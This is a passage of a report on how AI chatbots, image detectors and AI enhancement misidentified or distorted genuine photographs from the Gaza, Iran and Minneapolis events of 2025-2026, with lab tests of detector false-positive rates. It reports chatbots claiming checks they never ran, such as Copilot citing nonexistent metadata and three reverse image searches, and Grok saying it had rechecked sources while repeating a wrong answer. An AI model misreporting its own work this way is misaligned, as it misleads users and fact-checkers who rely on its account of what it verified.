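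This was one of several such errors that summer. Grok had already misidentified another of al-Qattaa's photographs of a starving child in Gaza as one taken in Yemen in 2016, and people then accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation for printing it. It also misidentified a girl photographed by the Associated Press at a Gaza community kitchen as a Yazidi fleeing Islamic State in 2014. That answer led users to demand that X flag the genuine picture as misinformation, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*.

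### The cemetery in Minab, March 2026

After the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, Grok gave at least two false origins for footage of the ruins. DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) found that Grok had linked genuine footage to the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. RTÉ cites a Catalan broadcaster's report that Grok attributed footage to a 2021 Islamic State attack on a school in Kabul. Some X users were claiming at the time that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda against the United States and Israel.

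When people asked chatbots about a photograph of graves that Iran's foreign minister had posted, Gemini placed the cemetery in Turkey and Grok placed it in Jakarta. *Incident 1493* (2026), in the AI Incident Database's public register of harms involving AI, lists both answers as false claims about an authentic picture, whose location researchers had identified using satellite imagery and other visual evidence. It records no correction by either company.

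Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer, influencer and supporter of India's governing party, told his followers that the picture showed Indonesia during Covid, in a reply to a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party. Alt News found that his post had more than 600,000 views and 3,000 shares by the time it published its check. The next day he posted the same sentence under a different photograph of the same burial site.

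Jha's answer resembles Grok's, but it is unclear whether he got it from there, since Alt News does not say how he arrived at it. Jha's post could also have influenced Grok's answer, because Grok searches posts on X when it responds and might find a confidently worded one with hundreds of thousands of views.

The photograph can be checked without trusting Iran's government. Reuters distributed it on 2 March but credited an Iranian source, so the distribution alone shows little more than that the picture was available by then. Alt News made its match to the Minab cemetery by comparing Google's map imagery with one of four photographs posted by the Iranian embassy in India. Oneindia reported that the Associated Press had separately verified state television video of dozens of fresh graves at a cemetery near the school. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026)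 counts at least eight points of detonation in satellite images of the school and the neighbouring naval compound. Together, this evidence rules out Turkey and Jakarta as the photograph's location, though it does not establish how many people are buried in the graves.

Another case from the same war shows how hard it can be to correct a chatbot. A real video showed fire running along drainage channels beside a Tehran street after Israeli strikes. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer in light of a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. According to RTÉ, Grok replied that it had rechecked the sources, and repeated that the clip was from Los Angeles.

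### How a chatbot arrives at the wrong place

A fact-checker normally starts with a reverse image search. Software such as TinEye turns the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a kind of fingerprint, then searches a database for matches. This can lead straight to the article that first published the photograph.

In 2025 chatbots usually did not do the same, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), though many users assume they do. For that article, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten published news photographs. The chatbot usually described the picture in words, used those words to write search queries, read the results and refined the queries until it settled on an answer.

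Much of the trouble starts with the description, because the same words fit many pictures. One version of ChatGPT mistook a house in Morocco damaged by the 2023 earthquake for one shelled in Ukraine. Both pictures show a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. A text search also favours events that have already been widely written about. In March 2026, a query about long rows of newly dug graves would presumably have returned years of coverage of Covid burials in Indonesia and earthquake victims in Turkey, and very little about Minab. This is a reconstruction, since outsiders cannot see which pages or learned patterns led to a particular answer, but it would explain why these chatbots so often named a famous earlier disaster.

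Grok mistook a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia for one of floods in Venice. It gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and the other clues pointed to Europe. A chatbot that gets the city wrong will also tend to get the date and photographer wrong, because it searches for them in coverage of the wrong event.

In the last step, writing the answer, the chatbot can describe checks it did not carry out. Microsoft's Copilot was given a screenshot of a photograph showing the aftermath of an earthquake in Myanmar. It reported that it had read the photograph's metadata, run three reverse image searches and consulted copyright records, and it concluded that a John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The screenshot had no such metadata. ChatGPT's account of the sleeping soldiers, which included an album title and a date it attributed to the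 metadata, also looks invented.

AI tools can also label a real picture AI-generated because a search failed to find it. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did this with a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza. Its explanation was that a thorough search had not found the image at any news agency, and that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press if it were real. The press had in fact published the picture. Every model in the test made this kind of mistake at least once, and some gave different verdicts for a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it.

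Another weakness of Grok is that it draws on X while users there are still arguing. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Community Note appeared under a disputed video. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok began citing the note within a minute and went on to cite it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic. This helps when the note is right, but in October 2025 Grok told users that the American channel MSNBC had passed off footage from 2017 as a current protest, when the footage was new. Grok had referred to a proposed Community Note that had not passed X's rating process, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025). Senator Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, and he later deleted his post.

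Correcting a chatbot often has no lasting effect. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told Orsini and Mahieddine that explaining a mistake to a chatbot does not change its training data or tuning. The next person to ask may therefore get the old answer, as happened with Mariam Dawwas. New articles on the web sometimes help. After publishing its fact checks, Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions again and found that some answers had improved, but one Gemini model still said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

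AI tools can sometimes trace a real picture correctly. Perplexity, an AI search engine, used number plates, stonework and muddy water to identify the correct place, date and photographer for the Valencia picture, but it did not do this for any of the other nine. Columbia Journalism Review also found that GPT-5 sometimes ran what looked like a real reverse image search and did better than the older models. Even so, all the models together gave a complete and correct origin in only 14 of 280 answers. Newer products may do better. Google said that Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same false claims.

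### Who spread the errors

Most people who asked a tool these questions probably wanted to know the answer. The clearest example is the woman who asked ChatGPT about the grainy image of soldiers. She published her doubts, checked further and retracted them within about a day. The Myanmar viewers had good reason to be suspicious, but did not know how a low-resolution copy affects a detector.

The public record mostly does not show what the influencers knew. Hinkle posted a result that AI or Not did give, and these reports do not show whether he had seen the contrary results. Jha has a history of false claims, according to Alt News, and he repeated this one under a second picture, which suggests at least carelessness. Carelessness is hard to distinguish from lying, and someone who shares a tool's result can always say they trusted the tool.

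The best evidence of deliberate deception in these cases is a manipulated picture rather than a detector's mistake. After Hinkle's post, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan published a picture of a puppy on a medical table and presented it as the original from which Israel had made the image of the burned body. ADL identifies the puppy picture as a manipulated version of the real photograph. Whoever made it must have known it was false, but someone else may have posted it.

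### Why the cases give no error rate

Fact-checkers write about striking mistakes and rarely about the times a chatbot correctly identifies a photograph of a protest. *Who gets Grokked the most*, published by Indicator, which investigates online deception, advises against trusting Grok on breaking news and war imagery, but cites research suggesting that Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts.

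The cases also overrepresent Grok. Its answers appear publicly under the post, where any reporter can find them, while an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini stays private unless someone shares a screenshot. RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok by X users on the first day of the Iran war. Many of those were probably not requests to check a picture, but even a small share would far exceed the number of errors that journalists have documented. Many more errors may have gone unnoticed, particularly with pictures from places where no news agency had a photographer.

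## Cases of false forensic analysis and AI-enhanced copies

In the Los Angeles and Gaza cases, people repeated a chatbot's wrong answer. In early 2026, during the Iran war and after a killing in Minneapolis, some people instead produced what looked like a forensic analysis of a genuine photograph. Others used AI software to sharpen a blurred frame, and the software's mistakes got mixed up with the argument about what had happened.

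### The Niloofar Square heatmaps

On 1 March 2026, Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran for the Student News Network, an outlet with ties to the Iranian state. The agencies Parspix and Abaca distributed his pictures, and The Guardian and The Telegraph published them. Soon an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmap overlays" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images". *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the overlays spread quickly and that people cited them as evidence.

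A forensic heatmap colours each part of a picture by how irregular a program finds it. If someone has pasted a face onto another body, the face should stand out. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the media verification group MeVer, found that the Niloofar overlays highlighted nothing meaningful. He added that detectors of AI-generated images typically judge the whole picture, and that maps of particular areas are more typical of checks for older kinds of manipulation, such as Photoshop retouching. İlke Demir, who runs a startup that works on tracing the origin of content, thought that AI had made the heatmaps themselves. Their colour key was labelled "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense. This is expert opinion about pictures posted on X, and anlen and Alimardani say only that the heatmaps "appear to be fabricated".

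Kouchari answered on Instagram the next day by posting the original and edited versions of his photographs side by side. Both versions show a young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas in the same positions, but the originals are flat and naturally lit, while the published ones are heavily processed. He wrote that he didn't expect even the raw photographs and "hundreds of other proofs" to change his accusers' minds. The post had 615 likes when he deleted it. The comparison is good evidence that he hadn't invented the scene, but it also shows why some viewers found the published pictures unnatural. Heavy processing can also confuse detectors, particularly when the editing filters use AI.

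Better evidence was already available in a commercial photo library. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in the frame. anlen and Alimardani call this independent corroboration, which slightly overstates it. Vakili worked for the same agencies, Parspix and Abaca, so someone who distrusted them could distrust both men. Still, a forger would have had to fabricate the same place from two angles, with everything in the right position, and the heatmaps did not explain how that could have been done.

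Few people who lived near the square could join the argument, because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet on 28 February, leaving connectivity at about 1 percent of its normal level.

### Error level analysis of a screenshot

On 9 March Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square celebrating the announcement of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times published the picture. It shows no abuse, but the attack on its authenticity is useful to study because the accusers published their supposed analysis.

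An X account called the "Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute", which describes itself as the work of a group co-founded by a scientist in Australia, said it had found signs of manipulation in a New York Times photograph of a Tehran square. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists these signs: uniform noise across the crowd, oddly clean values around the fountain, and flags so evenly spread that someone might have copied and pasted them. The first post in the thread drew more than 600,000 views. The conservative commentators Mark Levin and Eyal Yakoby were among those who took up the accusation, and they said the Times was spreading propaganda for the Iranian government. Some accounts also said the photograph was from 2020.

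The institute's main exhibit was an error level analysis, which looks for parts of a picture that have a different saving history from the rest. The JPEG format saves space by rounding. If it rounded to the nearest ten, a value of 37 would become 40, and saving the file again would not change the 40. (Real JPEG files round the strength of light and dark patterns in small blocks of pixels, and may need several saves before the values stop changing.) The analyst saves the picture once more at a known quality, subtracts the new version from the old one, and displays the differences as brightness. An object pasted in from elsewhere may have been saved fewer times than its surroundings, in which case it will change more and look brighter.

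Sharp edges and busy textures also change more than smooth areas, even in an untouched photograph, so a crowd waving flags should look brighter than a plain surface. A careful analyst therefore compares edges with similar edges and ignores the overall pattern. The method is also poorly suited to detecting AI-generated images, because a wholly generated image can have the same saving history throughout.

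Craig Silverman noticed that the institute had analyzed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the surrounding buttons and text, rather than the photograph itself. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, call such a file "basically useless" for forensics. Instagram compresses a picture when someone posts it, the phone redraws it to fit the screen, and the screenshot saves the whole screen as a new image. Every part of the new image was saved together, so most of the differences the method looks for are gone. The map instead shows the effect of Instagram's compression, the crisp edges of the buttons, and the contrast between crowded and plain areas.

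The same account presented a "normal map" as decisive evidence. In 3D graphics, a normal map uses colours to record which way each point on a surface faces, so that software can light it realistically. Applied to any flat photograph, the procedure just turns changes in brightness into vivid colours. Silverman calls this "forensic cosplay", meaning technical-looking images that imitate forensic analysis to support a conclusion already reached.

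A Times spokesperson said that Khamooshi's picture was genuine and called the analysis "dishonestly based" on a reposted version. Silverman thinks the institute did not understand its tools. Incompetence seems the simpler explanation, since a competent forger would probably have removed the Instagram buttons. The institute deleted the posts that called the picture fabricated, then suggested that it had only been reminding the media to verify. anlen and Alimardani describe a coordinated effort and say that the accusation had already taken hold among Iranians abroad. The view count shows that the accusation was widely viewed, but not how many people believed it or whether anyone had organised its spread.

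People can make this kind of mistake without any software. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, who was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. Garbled writing is a real warning sign that fact-checkers use, but manufacturers of cheap textiles often use misspelled English as decoration, so the blanket was poor evidence against him.

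People who want to discredit an authentic image can also add signs of AI generation to it. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza so that he appeared to have a third leg. The altered image circulated as supposed proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The open-source investigator Tal Hagin traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

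### Why enhancement invents detail

AI software can add false details to an image even when the person using it only wants a clearer picture. In a blurred video frame, a phone and a small pistol might appear as the same few dark pixels. Generative software fills in plausible details based on the images it was trained on and draws them as sharply as everything else, so viewers can't tell which details came from the camera.

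In the American case Puloka, the King County Superior Court excluded AI-enhanced video that the defence wanted to show. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* quotes the court's finding that the software had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the source footage contained and had "created false image detail".

Using AI to reconstruct faces is especially risky. After an immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, X users asked Grok to remove the agent's mask from a picture. Grok generated a face, and a name began to circulate with it. NPR (2026) reported that at least two men with that name became targets of anger, though they had no link to the shooting. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) reports that the newspaper later identified the agent, who did not look like the AI-generated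 face.

Unlike AI enhancement, AI generation makes a picture from a written request, without anyone having to be photographed. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, argues that the distinction matters because it determines whether a picture has any connection to a person whose life can be verified. It also matters in practice because an enhanced picture has an original that investigators can look for.

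The line between enhancing footage and generating it is thin, however, and the label "enhanced" can serve as an excuse. Later that January, a Facebook page posted a clip of an agent running with a gun taken from Alex Pretti moments before agents killed him. In the clip, the gun appears to go off in the agent's hand. The caption called the clip "AI enhanced", but Lead Stories judged that it should have said "AI-generated", because the software had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks to the original footage. NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality* reported that the clip had more than 44 million views and that nobody had established whether the agent fired Pretti's gun.

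### The Pretti still

Federal immigration agents shot and killed Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security said that he had approached officers with a handgun. Bystanders' videos, which Bellingcat and The New York Times verified, are evidence against this account. *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* (Roley, 2026) reports that the videos show him holding a phone, that he never drew his pistol, and that agents had apparently disarmed him before they fired.

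A very blurred frame from one of the videos shows Pretti going down with an agent's gun pointed at him. Somebody put that frame through an AI tool. Lead Stories laid the result over the original and found that the agent kneeling beside Pretti was missing his head and both hands in the AI version. Another agent's hand appears where the head should be, with a wedding ring that the blurred frame does not show. The tool also turned a boot into a chunk of ice.

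NBC News reported that the sharpened still had more than 9 million views on X, even with a Community Note saying AI had enhanced it. Critics of the agents shared it because it seemed to show the killing clearly, while some of the agents' defenders thought they saw a weapon in Pretti's right hand, where the genuine footage shows a phone. A different "enhancement" misled people in the opposite direction. *False Posts and Altered Images Distort Views of Minnesota Shooting* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that it changed Pretti's face and removed a gun from an agent's hand.

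On 28 January Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed the headless-agent picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killings. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that X users demanded an apology, and that his office regretted using an image that someone had "slightly edited". Durbin could have shown verified video of the same moment. By using the sharper copy, he gave his opponents a real mistake to discuss instead of the shooting.

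Correcting the picture was also awkward for people on his side. The Minnesota Star Tribune points out that anyone who told a friend "This is fake" could seem to be defending the agents, when they only meant that AI had altered the image.

It is harder to show that the still made people reject the genuine videos of the shooting. The best-documented rejection is of other footage, by people who sympathised with Pretti. On 28 January the media company The News Movement released a video of an earlier confrontation, filmed on 13 January. In it, Pretti kicks out the tail light of the agents' vehicle, and the agents pull him to the ground and use tear gas and pepper balls on the crowd. *“That's AI” (It Isn't)*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, collects replies from critics of the government who called the video AI slop or told others to stop sharing it.

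The video was genuine. Pretti's family confirmed that he was the man in it, and a local lawyer had filmed the same incident separately. Yet Grok told several users that the footage "appears to be AI-generated or altered", according to NBC News. The altered images of that week may have made people quicker to suspect the video, but people also had an obvious motive to reject it, because Trump and his supporters were using it to portray Pretti as violent. Those who rejected it also rejected evidence of how the agents had treated him eleven days before killing him.

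### A correct watermark on a real fire

A watermark reader could confirm that AI had altered the Pretti still, but not how much. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, a PolitiFact fact check, describes uploading the still to Gemini, which detected Google's SynthID watermark. Briceño calls the picture "AI-generated", while Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) calls it an enhanced frame of a real video. The watermark fits both descriptions, because Google's software marks a sharpened photograph the same way it marks an invented scene.

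Iranian strikes hit the area around Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March 2026, and a picture of a huge blaze there soon spread on social media. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that the SynthID check detected Google AI in the picture. The result was correct, but AFP also had the original, which shows the same scene with a much smaller fire, a smaller column of smoke and duller colours. Anyone who took the result to mean that there was no fire would have been wrong, and so would anyone who trusted the picture for the size of the fire. Only the comparison with the original showed both that the fire was real and how large it was.

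AFP used a similar comparison for a picture of an American pilot kneeling before a local man in Kuwait after parachuting from his jet. A video of the same encounter had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. But the picture carries a SynthID mark and shows the pilot with four fingers on each hand, which together would persuade most people that the scene was invented. AFP found an earlier, blurry copy on Telegram that otherwise matched it. Detectors rated the blurry copy as real, and it was probably the source of the sharp version.

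Even when nobody has forged a watermark, the tool that checks for it may be wrong. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID checker labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The politicians could still be mistaken, since a phone or editing program may apply AI without the user noticing.

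### Protesters in Hamadan and Tehran

Governments also publish enhanced pictures. On 31 December 2025, BBC Persian reporter Farzad Seifikaran shared a genuine video of protesters in Hamadan, Iran, standing their ground in front of a water cannon. The Israeli Foreign Ministry's Persian-language account then posted an AI-altered frame from the video. Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026) lists the errors: the protesters' hands merge with their bodies, one foot is missing, and the writing on the police vests is gibberish.

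The alteration also changed what the picture shows. In the sharpened version, an officer sprays two protesters with a hose, but in the video the water comes from outside the frame and an officer approaches with a loudspeaker, which the software may have turned into the hose. Seifikaran himself pointed out that the picture was altered. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the protest could point to a picture with obvious AI errors, published by a government hostile to Iran.

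Defenders of the Iranian state were looking for such arguments. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how they called videos of the crackdown fake, old or AI-generated, although independent checks and the victims' families confirmed that they were real. When the scale of the killing became impossible to deny, they blamed foreign agents and armed groups instead. Cameroon's minister had similarly offered several incompatible defences of the army.

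Two days before Seifikaran's post, a man dressed in black sat down in the middle of Jomhuri Street in central Tehran, in front of ranks of security forces on motorbikes. Iran International's *Tehran's Tank Man* (2025) reported that he was later beaten. The clip is shaky, so people may be tempted to sharpen it. If enhanced copies cast doubt on a clip like this, anyone defending it needs the original file and, ideally, the person who filmed it.

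On 1 June 2026 Masud Piyahu said in a new video that he had never denied filming the scene and would begin a ten-year prison sentence the next day. RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment* also reports that, according to his lawyers, he had posted the clip only on a private account and other people had spread it. By contrast, Kouchari, who worked for a state-affiliated outlet, could publish his originals on Instagram within a day. People who film the security forces may face prison if they vouch for their recordings.

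### Eight women and a retouched collage

On 21 April 2026, hours before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, President Trump posted a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release them. His post included a screenshot from Yakoby, who claimed that Iran was preparing to hang them. The White House repeated the message on X, and the State Department translated it for Iranian readers.

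Alimardani traced all eight names to real women whom Iranian forces had arrested, or who had disappeared, since the January protests. But somebody had given the portraits black backgrounds and smoothed the skin, probably with AI, which made them look fake. The claim about the women's cases was also wrong. Alimardani found a confirmed death sentence for only one, Bita Hemmati. Another, Mahboubeh Shabani, was charged with a capital offence for using her motorcycle to take wounded protesters away. Two were girls of 15 and 16 when security forces seized them, and two were already out on bail.

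Iran's judiciary called Trump's post "fake news" the same day. It said that some of the women had been freed and that the others would face prison at most if convicted. The first claim was true, which made the second sound credible, but the judiciary left out Hemmati's sentence and Shabani's charge. The next day Trump announced that Iran had cancelled the executions at his request and would free four of the women immediately. Alimardani found no court record, rights group or reporter that supported his figures.

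She argues that the retouching weakened the documentation of the women's cases. The retouching probably did not help, but the judiciary attacked the claim about executions, and could have said the same about unretouched portraits. AI became the focus only afterwards, when Iran's embassy in South Africa posted eight AI-generated women in hijab, said that Iran would execute them the next day, and added "Thanks to chatgpt". The joke depended on readers seeing little difference between Trump's enhanced portraits of real prisoners and the embassy's invented women.

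Earlier in 2026, the judiciary had used an AI fake more directly. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, had shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed guards moving political prisoners to a military base as human shields. The judiciary correctly identified the video as fake, then used it to dismiss reports about the treatment of prisoners in general as enemy psychological operations.

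### Why suspicion was often reasonable

People had good reason to doubt pictures from Iran, even those from professional photo agencies. In early March 2026 ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs after suspecting that AI had manipulated some of them. Baig and Kietzmann trace the fakes to an Iranian agency called SalamPix, which supplied them to Abaca in France. Abaca passed them to other agencies, and they eventually reached Der Spiegel and the Dutch broadcaster RTL. German law generally lets newsrooms rely on material from established agencies, and Deutsche Welle alone received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day, so few people further down the chain were likely to examine any one picture closely.

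Abaca had also distributed Kouchari's genuine photographs, so someone who knew about SalamPix could reasonably refuse to accept the Niloofar pictures on the agency's word alone. One of the SalamPix fakes was presented as showing Iranian security forces firing at protesters on 8 January, during a real crackdown in which they killed thousands. A viewer who correctly rejected that picture could still wrongly doubt that the massacre had happened.

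Alimardani and Rigot also trace suspicion to decades of official lies. In June 2025, they write, some Iranians did not believe that American and Israeli strikes were killing civilians until they saw the results themselves. Supporters of the protests also contributed false material. Al-Monitor's *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (2026) reports AI-made clips of the unrest, along with real footage from Greece and Nepal that people had passed off as Iranian.

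Americans had similar reasons for caution. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrested activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to make her appear to be crying. The homeland security secretary had posted the unaltered version minutes earlier, and video of the arrest shows no tears. DW also found entirely fabricated clips of immigration agents circulating among the genuine videos from Minneapolis, including one set at a New York subway station with the nonsensical name "Sotrée Seet".

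These were good reasons to check a picture before accepting it, but they were not evidence that any particular picture was false. Fact-checkers also exposed the SalamPix fakes in a very different way from the attack on Kouchari. Baig and Kietzmann pointed to nonsense lettering on a wall, vehicles that match no existing model and a gunman with two different shoes, all of which readers could see for themselves. With the Niloofar heatmaps, readers could check only the colours.

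## Tests of detectors and watermarks on real images

Laboratory tests can show how often tools reject genuine pictures, which case reports can't. Researchers run pictures of known origin through a tool and count its mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of genuine pictures that the tool wrongly flags.

The rates that researchers published in 2026 range from 0 to 98 percent. The tests used different tools, genuine pictures, fakes and cut-offs, so a rate means little without knowing how the test was designed.

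### Six free tools

In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), two investigators with law enforcement experience tried six tools that anyone can use. Three of the tools, Forensically, FotoForensics and InVID & WeVerify, produce error level analysis maps and similar overlays rather than a verdict, so the investigators had to interpret them. They did so for 100 pictures, 37 of them real, before comparing any result with the correct answer.

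Professionals using Forensically wrongly judged 11 of the 37 real pictures to be fake, or 30 percent. The rate was 43 percent with FotoForensics and 62 percent with InVID & WeVerify. In one genuine photograph, several of InVID & WeVerify's checks flagged the same area because they were all reacting to a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background, but their agreement looked like confirmation. In another, Forensically mistook the repeated shapes of a building for copied patches. Some of the 37 real pictures did contain edits, so a few of the flags may have been less wrong than the score suggests. Even so, professionals made these errors, and most people who share such maps on X are not professionals.

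The other three tools, DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and Bitmind, give a verdict and a confidence score. Each wrongly flagged four or five of the 60 real pictures (7 or 8 percent). With so few pictures, five errors are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 18 percent. The three also missed between 30 and 52 percent of the fakes, including all ten from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. One investigator, who had judged the same 150 pictures beforehand by eye using only zoom, wrongly rejected about as many real ones as the tools did but caught 94 percent of the fakes.

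### People and chatbots

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used the kind of pictures that people submit as evidence in consumer disputes. They collected 200 genuine photographs of subjects such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators imitate each one. Each of 136 volunteers without forensic training judged 20 pictures, half of them real. Four multimodal models (the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures) judged all 1,400.

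The volunteers wrongly rejected 35.8 percent of the real photographs on which they gave a verdict. The models, which were GPT-5.1, two versions of Gemini 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, rejected none of the 200. (A perfect score on 200 pictures still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent.)

Volunteers did worst on receipts and lists, where they rejected 51 percent of the real ones. They pointed to creases, warped paper and badly aligned text, all normal on a receipt. People made much the same mistake when they claimed Saeed Ismail was AI-generated because of the writing on his blanket. Tan and colleagues had told the volunteers that some pictures might be AI-generated, which probably made them look harder for flaws.

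The models called no real image fake, partly because they tended to label images real. On average they caught 44 percent of the AI-generated pictures, and only 6 percent of those from the most convincing generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A program that always answered "real" would also have a false positive rate of zero. UnivFD, a specialised detector in the same study, labelled almost every image real and caught none of the 1,200 fakes.

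Chatbots have called genuine news photographs AI-generated, but the models did well in this test, where Tan and colleagues asked them only to examine the picture. GPT-5 rejected a real photograph of destruction in Gaza because its search hadn't found the photograph at any news agency, an error a model can't make if it only examines the picture.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 24 detectors and models on pictures closer to those in the news. The test set contained 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs on similar subjects, most often public affairs and conflict. On average, the ten detectors that work from visual traces wrongly flagged 11.6 percent of the genuine photographs, the six models adapted for forensic work 17.8 percent, and the eight general multimodal models 5.6 percent. Individual results varied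 much more. Among the general models, Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged 1.6 percent and MiniMax-M3 16.6 percent, while the forensic model FakeVLM flagged nearly half.

Yu and colleagues also showed the models 126 of the AI pictures twice, once inside the original post or collage and once cropped to the picture alone. GPT-5.6 identified 62 percent as AI-generated with the surroundings and 34 percent without them, so it was evidently relying on captions, labels and other clues around the picture. Relying on these clues helps when a caption correctly labels a picture as AI-generated, but the result suggests that a false caption calling a real photograph AI-generated might also sway the model, which the study did not test.

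The genuine photographs in that collection can all be traced to a named photographer, an editorial record or an archive, because the testers had to be sure they were real. Any test can include only pictures of known origin, so it leaves out the recordings people argue about longest, which are those nobody can trace, such as an anonymous clip from a country that has cut off the internet.

### Phone pictures and the choice of cut-off

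In the largest recent test, *LAION-Mobile* (September 2026), von Stryk and Keuper ran twelve research detectors on 9,115 real phone photographs, though they ran one slow detector on only 738. They set each detector's cut-off so that the percentage of fakes it missed would equal the percentage of real pictures it wrongly flagged.

They needed fakes to find that point, and the result depended on which fakes they chose. When they set the cut-off with pictures from an older kind of generator, several detectors looked safe, flagging 11 percent or fewer of the phone photographs. With modern AI pictures, the same detectors flagged between 17 and 91 percent. UnivFD's rate rose from 0.2 to 39.1 percent.

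The reason is that these detectors give modern fakes much the same scores as real photographs. Given one fake and one real photograph, the best of the twelve would score the fake higher about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A cut-off low enough to flag such fakes therefore also flags many real photographs. An advertised low false positive rate may hold only at a cut-off where the detector misses most of the fakes people now generate.

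The detectors tested were research programs rather than commercial products. The most common phones were iPhones from roughly 2011 to 2017. Only 212 of the 935,399 pictures came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the test can't show how well detectors work on pictures from current phones, which process images more heavily.

*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) explains that some phones now use generative AI for digital zoom and night photography, and that this AI can invent parts of the scene. Somebody filming a night raid from a distant window needs both features. Their picture may have been enhanced by AI before they see it, and there may be no untouched original for comparison. von Stryk and Keuper count a phone picture as real if the camera captured a physical scene, whatever the phone did to it afterwards. That definition is right for deciding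 whether a raid happened, but a detector may still flag the picture because it contains invented pixels, and it wouldn't exactly be malfunctioning.

### Why conflict footage is hard

Compression causes much of the difficulty. Many detectors look for faint traces in an image's fine detail, which compression discards to save space. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system that combined five detectors. In a test on 2,000 pictures, it flagged 66 real ones as fake and missed 40 fakes. The pictures it got wrong were more compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36. They were also slightly brighter, so the test doesn't support the idea that darkness alone confuses detectors.

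Compression can make real pictures look more like fakes to a detector. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that, in one detection method, saving real pictures in WebP, a compressed format that many websites use, raised their scores by about one standard deviation, while the scores of generated pictures hardly changed. If the scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off wrongly flags 5 percent of uncompressed real pictures, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 26 percent. A correction brought the real pictures nearly back to their original scores, but it also lowered the scores of compressed fakes by about one standard deviation, so more of them would go undetected.

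War footage may have gone through several rounds of this. In June 2025, WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and human rights groups with forensic experts, received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that had been recorded from a monitor playing security camera footage. Wojciak and anlen (2025) describe this case in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*. They also point out a more basic problem. Many detectors look for signs of manipulation in faces, so they have little to analyze when a video shows an explosion, a fire or soldiers moving at night.

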